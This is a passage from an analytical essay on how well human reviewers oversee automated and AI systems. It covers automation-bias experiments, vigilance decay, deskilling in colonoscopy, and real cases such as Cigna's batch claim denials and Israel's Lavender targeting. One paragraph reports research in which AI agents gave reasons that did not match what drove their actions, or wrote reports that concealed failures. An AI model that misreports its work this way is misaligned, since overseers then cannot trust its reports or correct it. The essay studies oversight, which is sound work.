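Unlike a gauge alert, a language model can give reasons and cite sources for a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then gave a final answer.

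In 48 cases, the doctors started with a right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors abandoned their answer in 17 of them, or 35 percent. Their decision depended heavily on the citations. They gave up the right answer in only 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, compared with 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The doctors in those 23 cases had opened the sources, compared them with the answer and formed a view, so they were not rubber-stamping. The review itself misled them. Chanda and colleagues point out that under pure automation bias, doctors would have accepted nearly all advice, right or wrong. The experiment could not show that the citations caused the change, because the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Doctors who were already unsure of their own answer may have been quicker to see support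 for CORA's. Still, the result is a reason not to treat effort as proof of protection, because a system that can make a wrong answer look well supported can get it past a careful reviewer.

The procedure probably also kept the number of errors down, because the doctors had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's advice and so had an answer of their own to defend. *Trusting the Tool* lists committing first among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

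Randomised trials of language models also suggest that people follow faulty advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites one in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a state-of-the-art model was wrong. This extends the older results on alerts and image readings to conversational systems. But a doctor can ask a chatbot to defend its answer, and it is not yet clear whether this makes errors easier or harder to catch.

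### Identifying aircraft

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that people ignore advice at least as readily as they follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

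People changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with little knowledge or experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that some knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, the rates include changes after both right and wrong advice, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness.

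A more basic problem with using this experiment to test the premise is that many participants could not do the task. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who were guessing could not have recognized a wrong recommendation, and it was quite reasonable for them to follow one described as coming from a well-tested system.

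A later experiment used people who were better at the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets had correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, and the comparison group 52 percent. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation against a guide.

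When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it at a predicted rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they did not test the training itself. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar.

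Both rates are far below Skitka's 65 percent. One likely reason is that these participants had already given an answer and had to change it to follow the AI, whereas Skitka's students only had to press the button the aid indicated. Human approval of an AI's proposal is usually closer to Skitka's setup, because the reviewer sees the proposal before working on the case.

Kahn and colleagues also found that participants failed to follow correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers classed about 45 percent of rounds in both groups as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement. As they acknowledge, their measure includes people who simply felt sure of their first answer, so it is weak evidence that people distrusted the AI.

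Real operators have ignored correct information from a machine, with terrible results. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes, who had the final decision, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cummings puts more blame on the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Controllers had to work this out by hand during combat, and they believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away.

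### More errors on faulty cases, fewer overall

A machine can lead people into new errors and still improve their overall performance. In Skitka's study, students with the automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it got about 83 correct and those without it about 72. On the 12 events where the aid was wrong, students with it got about 6 correct and those without it about 12.

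Whether a decision aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. In Skitka's results, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was wrong. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, it helps overall when 0.13 × (1 − *f*) is greater than 0.52 × *f*, or when *f* is below about 20 percent. This is a rough guide, because people would probably trust an aid less if it failed more often. But it shows why people's tendency to follow wrong advice is a poor argument for abandoning an aid that is usually right.

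The aid's messages were right for 88 of the 100 events, so a machine that carried out its own instructions would have scored 88. Adding a person raised the score by less than one, because the students correctly handled between five and six of the 12 events that the aid got wrong but got about five of the others wrong themselves.

In the study of CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent alone to 82.6 percent with CORA's help. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the published counts imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the doctors would have done better on average by copying every answer. They lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice, which they did in 61 of the cases where they had started out wrong, than by accepting wrong advice.

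Larger trials have also found that doctors add little to a good model's accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not automatically outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or for a second opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

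Oversight exists mainly because some errors do more harm than others, so these averages alone don't show that the human should stop interfering. If the doctors had copied CORA every time, they would have lost all 48 of the answers that they had right and it had wrong, instead of 17. Their interference lowered average accuracy by a few points, but they stopped about two-thirds of the errors that they were equipped to stop. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm those errors would do. An aid that prevents a hundred small dosing mistakes but leads a doctor into a fatal one still improves the average.

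Writers on AI risk were concerned with rare errors of this kind, so the share of faulty outputs that people accept bears most directly on their argument. That share was about 8 percent for the cadets and 65 percent for Skitka's students, while virtually all the pilots acted on the false fire message. These experiments therefore support a weaker premise than the one in the early stories. People often follow a machine when they could have caught its error, but they don't always do so. Approval can still be unreliable under this weaker premise, because a reviewer who stops two-thirds of catastrophic proposals will let one through fairly soon if the system keeps making them.

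### A laboratory session and a working year

Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than people would tolerate in a working system. The aid was wrong on 12 percent of events in Skitka's simulator, and the suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of the last 40 mammograms. In the aircraft experiments, half of the possible recommendations were wrong. Researchers need frequent errors because a study with one error in a thousand cases would need an enormous number of participants. People who often see errors have good reason to stay alert, so the experiments may well understate how often reviewers would accept a rare error.

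Low stakes probably make these experiments overstate how often people follow a machine that is wrong. Skitka's students risked nothing by pressing the wrong button, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for completing the survey. People might check more carefully if a mistake could kill a patient or end their own careers. But the misread electrocardiograms suggest that real responsibility does not remove the problem, and fear of blame can push a reviewer towards agreeing with the machine.

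Little field evidence shows which of these effects is larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which assesses general-purpose AI, lists human oversight among the safeguards for AI systems in use. It says a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. Hospitals and governments are thus relying on human approval, in most cases without knowing what share of serious errors it stops.

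Like the prescribing experiment, these studies provide very little evidence about change over time. Skitka's eight flights took just over an hour in total, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes.

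## Why checking falls as errors become rare

A clerk who handles thirty files a day, using a system that gets one file in a thousand wrong, would see an error about once every seven weeks. The early writers expected people to check less after such long runs of correct outputs, and a simple comparison of the effort and benefit of checking explains why this might happen.

### When a check pays

Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, checking is worth the effort only when

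*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes $5 worth of a clerk's time and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error she lets through costs her $1,000. Checking pays only while more than 1 output in 160 is wrong. If 1 output in 50 is wrong, each $5 check saves her $16 on average. If the system improves until only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, each check saves her 80 cents, so she has good reason to stop even if she is as conscientious as before.

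Now suppose that an error costs society $1 million, of which only $1,000 falls on the clerk. Checking is worthwhile for society until errors are rarer than 1 in 160,000, but the clerk will stop once they are rarer than 1 in 160, which is far too early. At one error in 1,000, each check she skips saves her $5 and costs society an average of $800.

The clerk also has to estimate *q* using only what she has seen. A standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the error rate is to add one to the number of errors seen, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first sum by the second. By this rule, her estimate falls to 1 in 160 after 158 correct files, which takes her less than six working days. If she knew of past failures, her estimate would take longer to fall that far.

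Once she stops checking, she will learn of an error only if it comes to light in some other way, so if the system gets worse after an update, she may go on believing in the old error rate. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the benefit of catching an error in the file being checked, although each check also tells her something about later files. Checking one file in twenty at random would cost her an average of 25 cents per file and keep her estimate roughly up to date. A reviewer who took this into account would therefore check less often but never stop entirely.

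### Steady and unsteady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that a machine's record of reliability affects how well people monitor it. Forty people used a flight simulator in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed.

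*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and the routine caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. The researchers warned participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. People whose routine varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of these, while the detection rate stayed low among those whose routine had constant reliability. Both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges without automation.

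Near the end, the researchers switched the routine off for 20 minutes without warning. People who had used the steady routine then caught more malfunctions than before, but they never matched the other group. A visible breakdown can evidently restore attention only partly, at least in the first 20 minutes.

One result does not fit the cost-benefit account well. Among people with a steady routine, it made no significant difference whether the routine missed two or seven of every sixteen malfunctions. Someone weighing costs and benefits should watch a routine that misses seven much more closely. Each of these subgroups probably had only about six people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. But the researchers had predicted that steadiness would matter, using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and strengthen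 that view each time the device behaves the same way. On this explanation, people can become complacent about a mediocre system as long as its performance is predictable.

Competing tasks mattered too. When monitoring was their only task, people in the 1993 study detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine was steady. When they also had to handle steering and fuel, they seem to have neglected the gauges because watching them took attention away from those tasks. A reviewer with a single duty might therefore check more reliably than one who fits approvals in around other work.

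These experiments are only weak evidence of decay over months. The sessions totaled two hours, and in the 1992 experiment the gap widened at least partly because people with the unsteady routine improved. Participants were also on the loop, since the routine corrected malfunctions without asking them, whereas an approval request at least puts each case in front of the reviewer. The steady but poor routine had an even chance of error, which is far less reliable than the near-perfect systems the early writers had in mind.

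### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Airport screeners and radiologists face the rarity problem in a purer form, because they examine every image and almost none contains what they are looking for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, describes an experiment he published with two colleagues in 2005. Untrained volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures made to resemble X-rays of luggage. When only 2 percent of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed a far larger share of the tools than when half did, and they raised fewer false alarms.

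Rarity alone was enough to make these volunteers miss more. No machine had advised them, so misplaced trust in automation cannot explain the result. This makes the premise about good records more plausible, since someone reviewing a reliable system's outputs is also searching for something that is rarely there.

Professionals show the same pattern in their ordinary work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them without knowing which cases were part of the study. With the extra cases, about 1 percent of the mammograms they saw showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session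 and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than rarity. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. They still found more, though one would expect this knowledge to make them less careful. The study is especially useful here because it measured experienced people doing their real job, looking for something about as rare as the errors of a fairly good AI system.

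Rarity mostly seems to change how much evidence people want before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people needed before reporting one, called the criterion, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from everything else, did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger increases in the criterion, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average, but the direction was consistent.

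Some of this shift is good reasoning. If a warning sign is ten times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones, and half of all outputs are faulty, an output with the sign has a 91 percent chance of being faulty. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, the chance is 9 percent, and a reviewer who dismisses the sign will usually be right. Dismissing it may still be a costly mistake, because with the clerk's figures from earlier, a 9 percent chance of error makes a $5 check worth about $73 even to her. A sensible reviewer would skim most files and closely check those with a warning sign, which is much better than rubber-stamping, provided that the dangerous errors carry one.

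People's criterion shifted further in studies that told them after every picture whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues think that constantly being told that nothing was there strengthens the expectation that nothing will be. Many office reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. But the radiologists in the clinic had no immediate feedback either, and they still missed far more cancers there than in the later session.

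There is some dispute about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers how much harm a missed error can do may not help much, because the difficulty is keeping their minds on the task. If reviewers miss errors mainly because they require too much evidence before flagging one, the same advice might persuade them to act on weaker evidence.

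People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had little at stake and few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Even a reviewer of AI outputs who regularly catches ordinary mistakes has the same difficulty with a kind of failure she has never seen.

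### Bainbridge's ironies

A reviewer who checks less also gets less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to handle whatever they could not automate. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest, and by then may have done nothing but watch for months.

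She argued that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may be clumsy when he takes the controls. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they can properly learn this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The first generation of monitors had run their plants by hand and were still "riding on their skills", but their successors would never have developed those skills.

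Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants often tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a signature on every AI output could fail in the same way.

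Bainbridge argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can then only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the person's judgement of its decisions should count. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

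She did not think operators always defer. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skill gave people status and some confidence that they could cope, and they did not give it up willingly. Operators with enough pride in their work may resist a machine even when it performs well, although this becomes harder once nobody remembers how to do the job by hand.

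Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Organisations are tempted to cut training instead, because these systems work so well.

Loss of skill also makes checking less worthwhile. If the clerk's chance of catching an error falls from 80 to 40 percent, and a check takes her twice as long, checking stops being worth her time once errors are rarer than 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 160. She then checks less, gets less practice and becomes worse at checking. A decline that began as a sensible response to a good record could continue even if the record stopped improving.

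Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They expect the problem to be worst for people who learn a task with an agent's help from the start, since they may never acquire the skills to oversee it. Gitau (2026) raises a similar concern in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* about pathologists who examine bone marrow for signs of blood cancer. As AI takes over routine slides, pathologists see less of the full range of cells and may become less able to recognise when the system is wrong. This forecast is based on how expertise develops, and it is hard to measure whether it happens.

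### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known attempt to measure deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four centres in Poland that introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. During a trial at the centres, the tool was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without AI before and after they began using it regularly.

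In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Over about three months after it arrived, the rate was 22.4 percent in colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

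But other things had changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or a longer trend could still have contributed. Doctors also found no fewer advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, per colonoscopy, though these were too rare for the study to detect a small change.

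This may be closer to complacency than to the fading skills Bainbridge described. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like in three months. According to Scientific American, the study suggested that continuous exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused". If so, the doctors had become used to the machine's help and looked less carefully on the days without it, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

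A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference well within chance. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

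The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to small growths. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland did not change, which hints that the decline there may have been limited in this way. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. Finally, the margins of error overlap. Taken at face value, and ignoring the difference in measures, both studies are compatible with a fall of between 11 and 24 percent in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth.

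The Norwegian trial was prospective and had more than three times as many colonoscopies, so it is a reason to doubt that AI reliably damages doctors' performance within months. It provides little evidence about effects over ten years, or on doctors who train with AI from their first day. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's own mistakes, the question that matters most for oversight.

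### The case for checking less

Checking less is often the right response to a good record. If the reviewer bears all the consequences of errors and knows how common they are, she should stop checking when the harm a check is likely to prevent no longer justifies the effort. An organisation that insists on a full review of every output beyond that point wastes her time and may even get worse results. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid reduced performance because operators kept making every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

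Evans and colleagues likewise call people's response to rare targets "probably adaptive" under most circumstances. Someone who thinks he has seen a flying saucer is usually wrong, so he should want more evidence. Wolfe compares deciding when to stop searching to berry picking, where the best strategy is to leave a bush once it yields less than the average bush, even if some berries remain. These habits become dangerous in work where a single missed item can kill someone.

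The same question applies to the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If the tool is always on, patients may be better off overall even if their doctors have become less attentive. A comment on the Polish study, published by the Science Media Centre, gives this argument and the objection that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

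A different objection is that people abandon machines too readily. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015, people chose whether to stake a reward on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This is the best-known demonstration of algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues later reported among the West Point cadets.

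Because one visible error could undo months of trust, this kind of aversion would interrupt the decline in checking, which might fall slowly and then jump after each failure. The improvement in the simulator after the routine broke down is consistent with this. But people turn against a machine only after they see it err. A forecaster's errors become obvious as soon as the outcome is known, while a reviewer of a very reliable system sees few errors, and if she has stopped checking, she sees only those that cause visible trouble. Algorithm aversion therefore gives little protection against errors that are rare and hard to notice.

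### What a good record leaves out

The cost-benefit case for checking less depends on how often serious errors occur, which is hard to learn from ordinary experience. In the earlier example, society should want the clerk to keep checking until million-dollar errors are rarer than 1 in 160,000. To be 95 percent confident that they are, she would need to see about 480,000 outputs in a row without one. At thirty files a day and 250 working days a year, that would take her 64 years. Yet within six days, her own estimate of the error rate had fallen far enough for her to stop checking.

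Even a record that long would help only if future cases resembled past ones. Gitau explains how an average can hide failures in a particular group. An AI that classifies bone-marrow cells may do well on typical cancerous cells but fail on an unusual form that is most common in aggressive disease, where the classification matters most for treatment. Machines have few examples of rare cases to learn from, and reviewers get little practice with them, so both are likely to miss some of the same ones. A calculation that treats their errors as independent will therefore make the pair look safer than it is.

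A good record can continue while a fault is developing. Bainbridge described how automatic controls in industrial plants can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Until then, the operator sees normal readings and has more reason to relax.

Deliberate concealment is harder still to catch, because it removes the warning signs that a selective reviewer relies on. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. If such an error occurs once in 1,000 cases and costs $1 million, a check that catches 80 percent of them is worth $800 per case. A check that catches only 1 in 250, because the reviewer reads nothing except the agent's own report, is worth $4, less than the $5 it costs. The reviewer would need evidence that the agent could not have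 written or altered, since reading the report more carefully would not help much.

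## How volume and speed shrink each review

If 2,400 cases arrive in an eight-hour day, even a reviewer who never loses concentration has only 12 seconds for each. If a proper review takes five minutes, she can do 96 of them, or 4 percent, and the rest must wait or go through unread.

Suppose that 1 case in 100 is wrong, so that 24 errors arrive each day, and that a full review catches 80 percent of the errors it covers. If the reviewer fully reviews 96 cases chosen at random, she will stop about 0.8 errors a day on average. If she instead skims all 2,400 and catches 10 percent of the errors, she will stop about 2.4. Skimming stops more errors as long as a 12-second look catches more than about 3 percent of them. But a skim catches only errors that show on the screen, so she will miss any that she could find only by opening another file.

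A large number of cases reduces the average time available for each, but adding reviewers can restore it. Adding reviewers doesn't help much when a deadline limits the time for a single case. If a missile will land in 30 seconds, a hundred reviewers still have only 30 seconds to decide. In-the-loop control doesn't itself impose a deadline, so any deadline comes from something else, such as an approaching missile or a manager who wants the queue cleared.

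### Ten seconds to veto

The US Army's Patriot missile system was an early example of review under a deadline. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She dates the shootdowns to 2004, but the army report she cites is from 2003.

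The operators were on the loop and had ten seconds, which is hardly enough to read a display and ask somebody a question. But Cummings also describes the displays as confusing and often incorrect, and the operators as poorly trained for a very complex system. With a full minute, they might only have spent longer studying the wrong information, so the case can't show that the lack of time caused the airmen's deaths.

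In a 2012 report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch raised a similar worry about the crews of missile-defence systems that do wait for a human command. Israel's Iron Dome formally keeps a human in the loop, but when it recommends a response to an incoming rocket, the operator must decide almost at once whether to fire, or the interceptor will be too late. Quick approval may be the right policy even for an operator with time to think, because an unnecessary interception usually wastes a missile, while a missed rocket may kill people on the ground.

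### Denials by the batch

Most reviewers don't face emergencies, but a high volume of cases can still shorten each review. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, a computer program flagged claims when the patient's condition was not on the company's list of accepted conditions for the test or procedure. Company doctors then signed the denials. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

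At that average, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The records also list 121,000 denials by a single doctor in the same period. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours every working day, she could have spent only about ten seconds on each. That is enough to conclude that she did not study the files, even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

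Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that it built the program, PXDX, to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no one was denied care. Patients sued Cigna in California, and the company called their lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. A U.S. House committee also opened an investigation, HealthLeaders reports. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, but former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers were counts of denials.

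The early writers expected a system to produce so many outputs that reviewers could not keep up. But Cigna seems to have decided first that doctors would not review the files, and the volume followed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost less than denying the claim, and Cigna had been paying. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the PXDX program, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims it handled.

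One internal presentation shows that the savings depended on skipping the review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a review costing even $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million and the change would have lost money.

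The Cigna case is good evidence that a legally required approval can become just a signature. It is weak evidence of decay, because nobody at Cigna describes a period in which doctors read these files carefully and then gradually stopped. The program also didn't gain authority of its own. It applied a list that people at the company had written, much as the Polish program applied the ministry's points table.

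It is also unclear how many denials a longer review would have reversed. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and if that was true of nearly all of them, reading the files would have changed little. ProPublica describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover although the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This second review, by a doctor applying the insurer's reasoning, was not enough, and the denial stood until an independent doctor overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

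### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers put Lavender's accuracy at 90 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants.

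One of the officers, identified as B., said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. In the passage that Common Dreams quotes, he said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man who wasn't a militant, and Fortune notes that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers.

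B. also described a change over time, which the Cigna records do not show. He said the officers at first checked that the machine had not got confused, but at some point they came to rely on it and confirmed only the target's sex. Friedman and Kahn had imagined a very similar change in intensive care thirty years earlier. But this is one unnamed man's recollection, and it does not show how much of the change came from growing trust in Lavender and how much from growing pressure to approve.

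B.'s figures also suggest that a shortage of time was only part of the problem. Checking 60 targets for 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. If he had an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each target. He may well have had other duties, but it seems more likely that he or his commanders judged that longer checks weren't worth doing.

Other officers said the pressure came from their superiors, according to the Guardian's account of the same sources in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Afterwards, superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. Longreads (2024), quoting +972, reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check the underlying intelligence.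 RUSI, a British defence institute, suggests in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that hurried reviews probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

Some people in the military had seen approval itself as the obstacle. In a passage that Progressive Hub reprints, +972 quotes an author who hoped a machine would relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye it was "not feasible at all" to have a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza. If each name on a list of 37,000 took an hour to review, 100 analysts would need about 46 working days. An army could do this, but much more slowly than commanders wanted.

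The Israeli army disputes the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the "system" is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two versions and finds them at least partly compatible. That seems right, because the army mostly describes what its rules required while the officers describe what they did, though if both are accurate, the rules gave little protection.

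More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to examine good evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who spent an hour on such data might have become more confident but no more accurate.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026 by striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American forces used the Maven Smart System in their planning, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps produce target lists. That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children.

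A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says that officials added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, each with a large amount of intelligence, some of it several years old.

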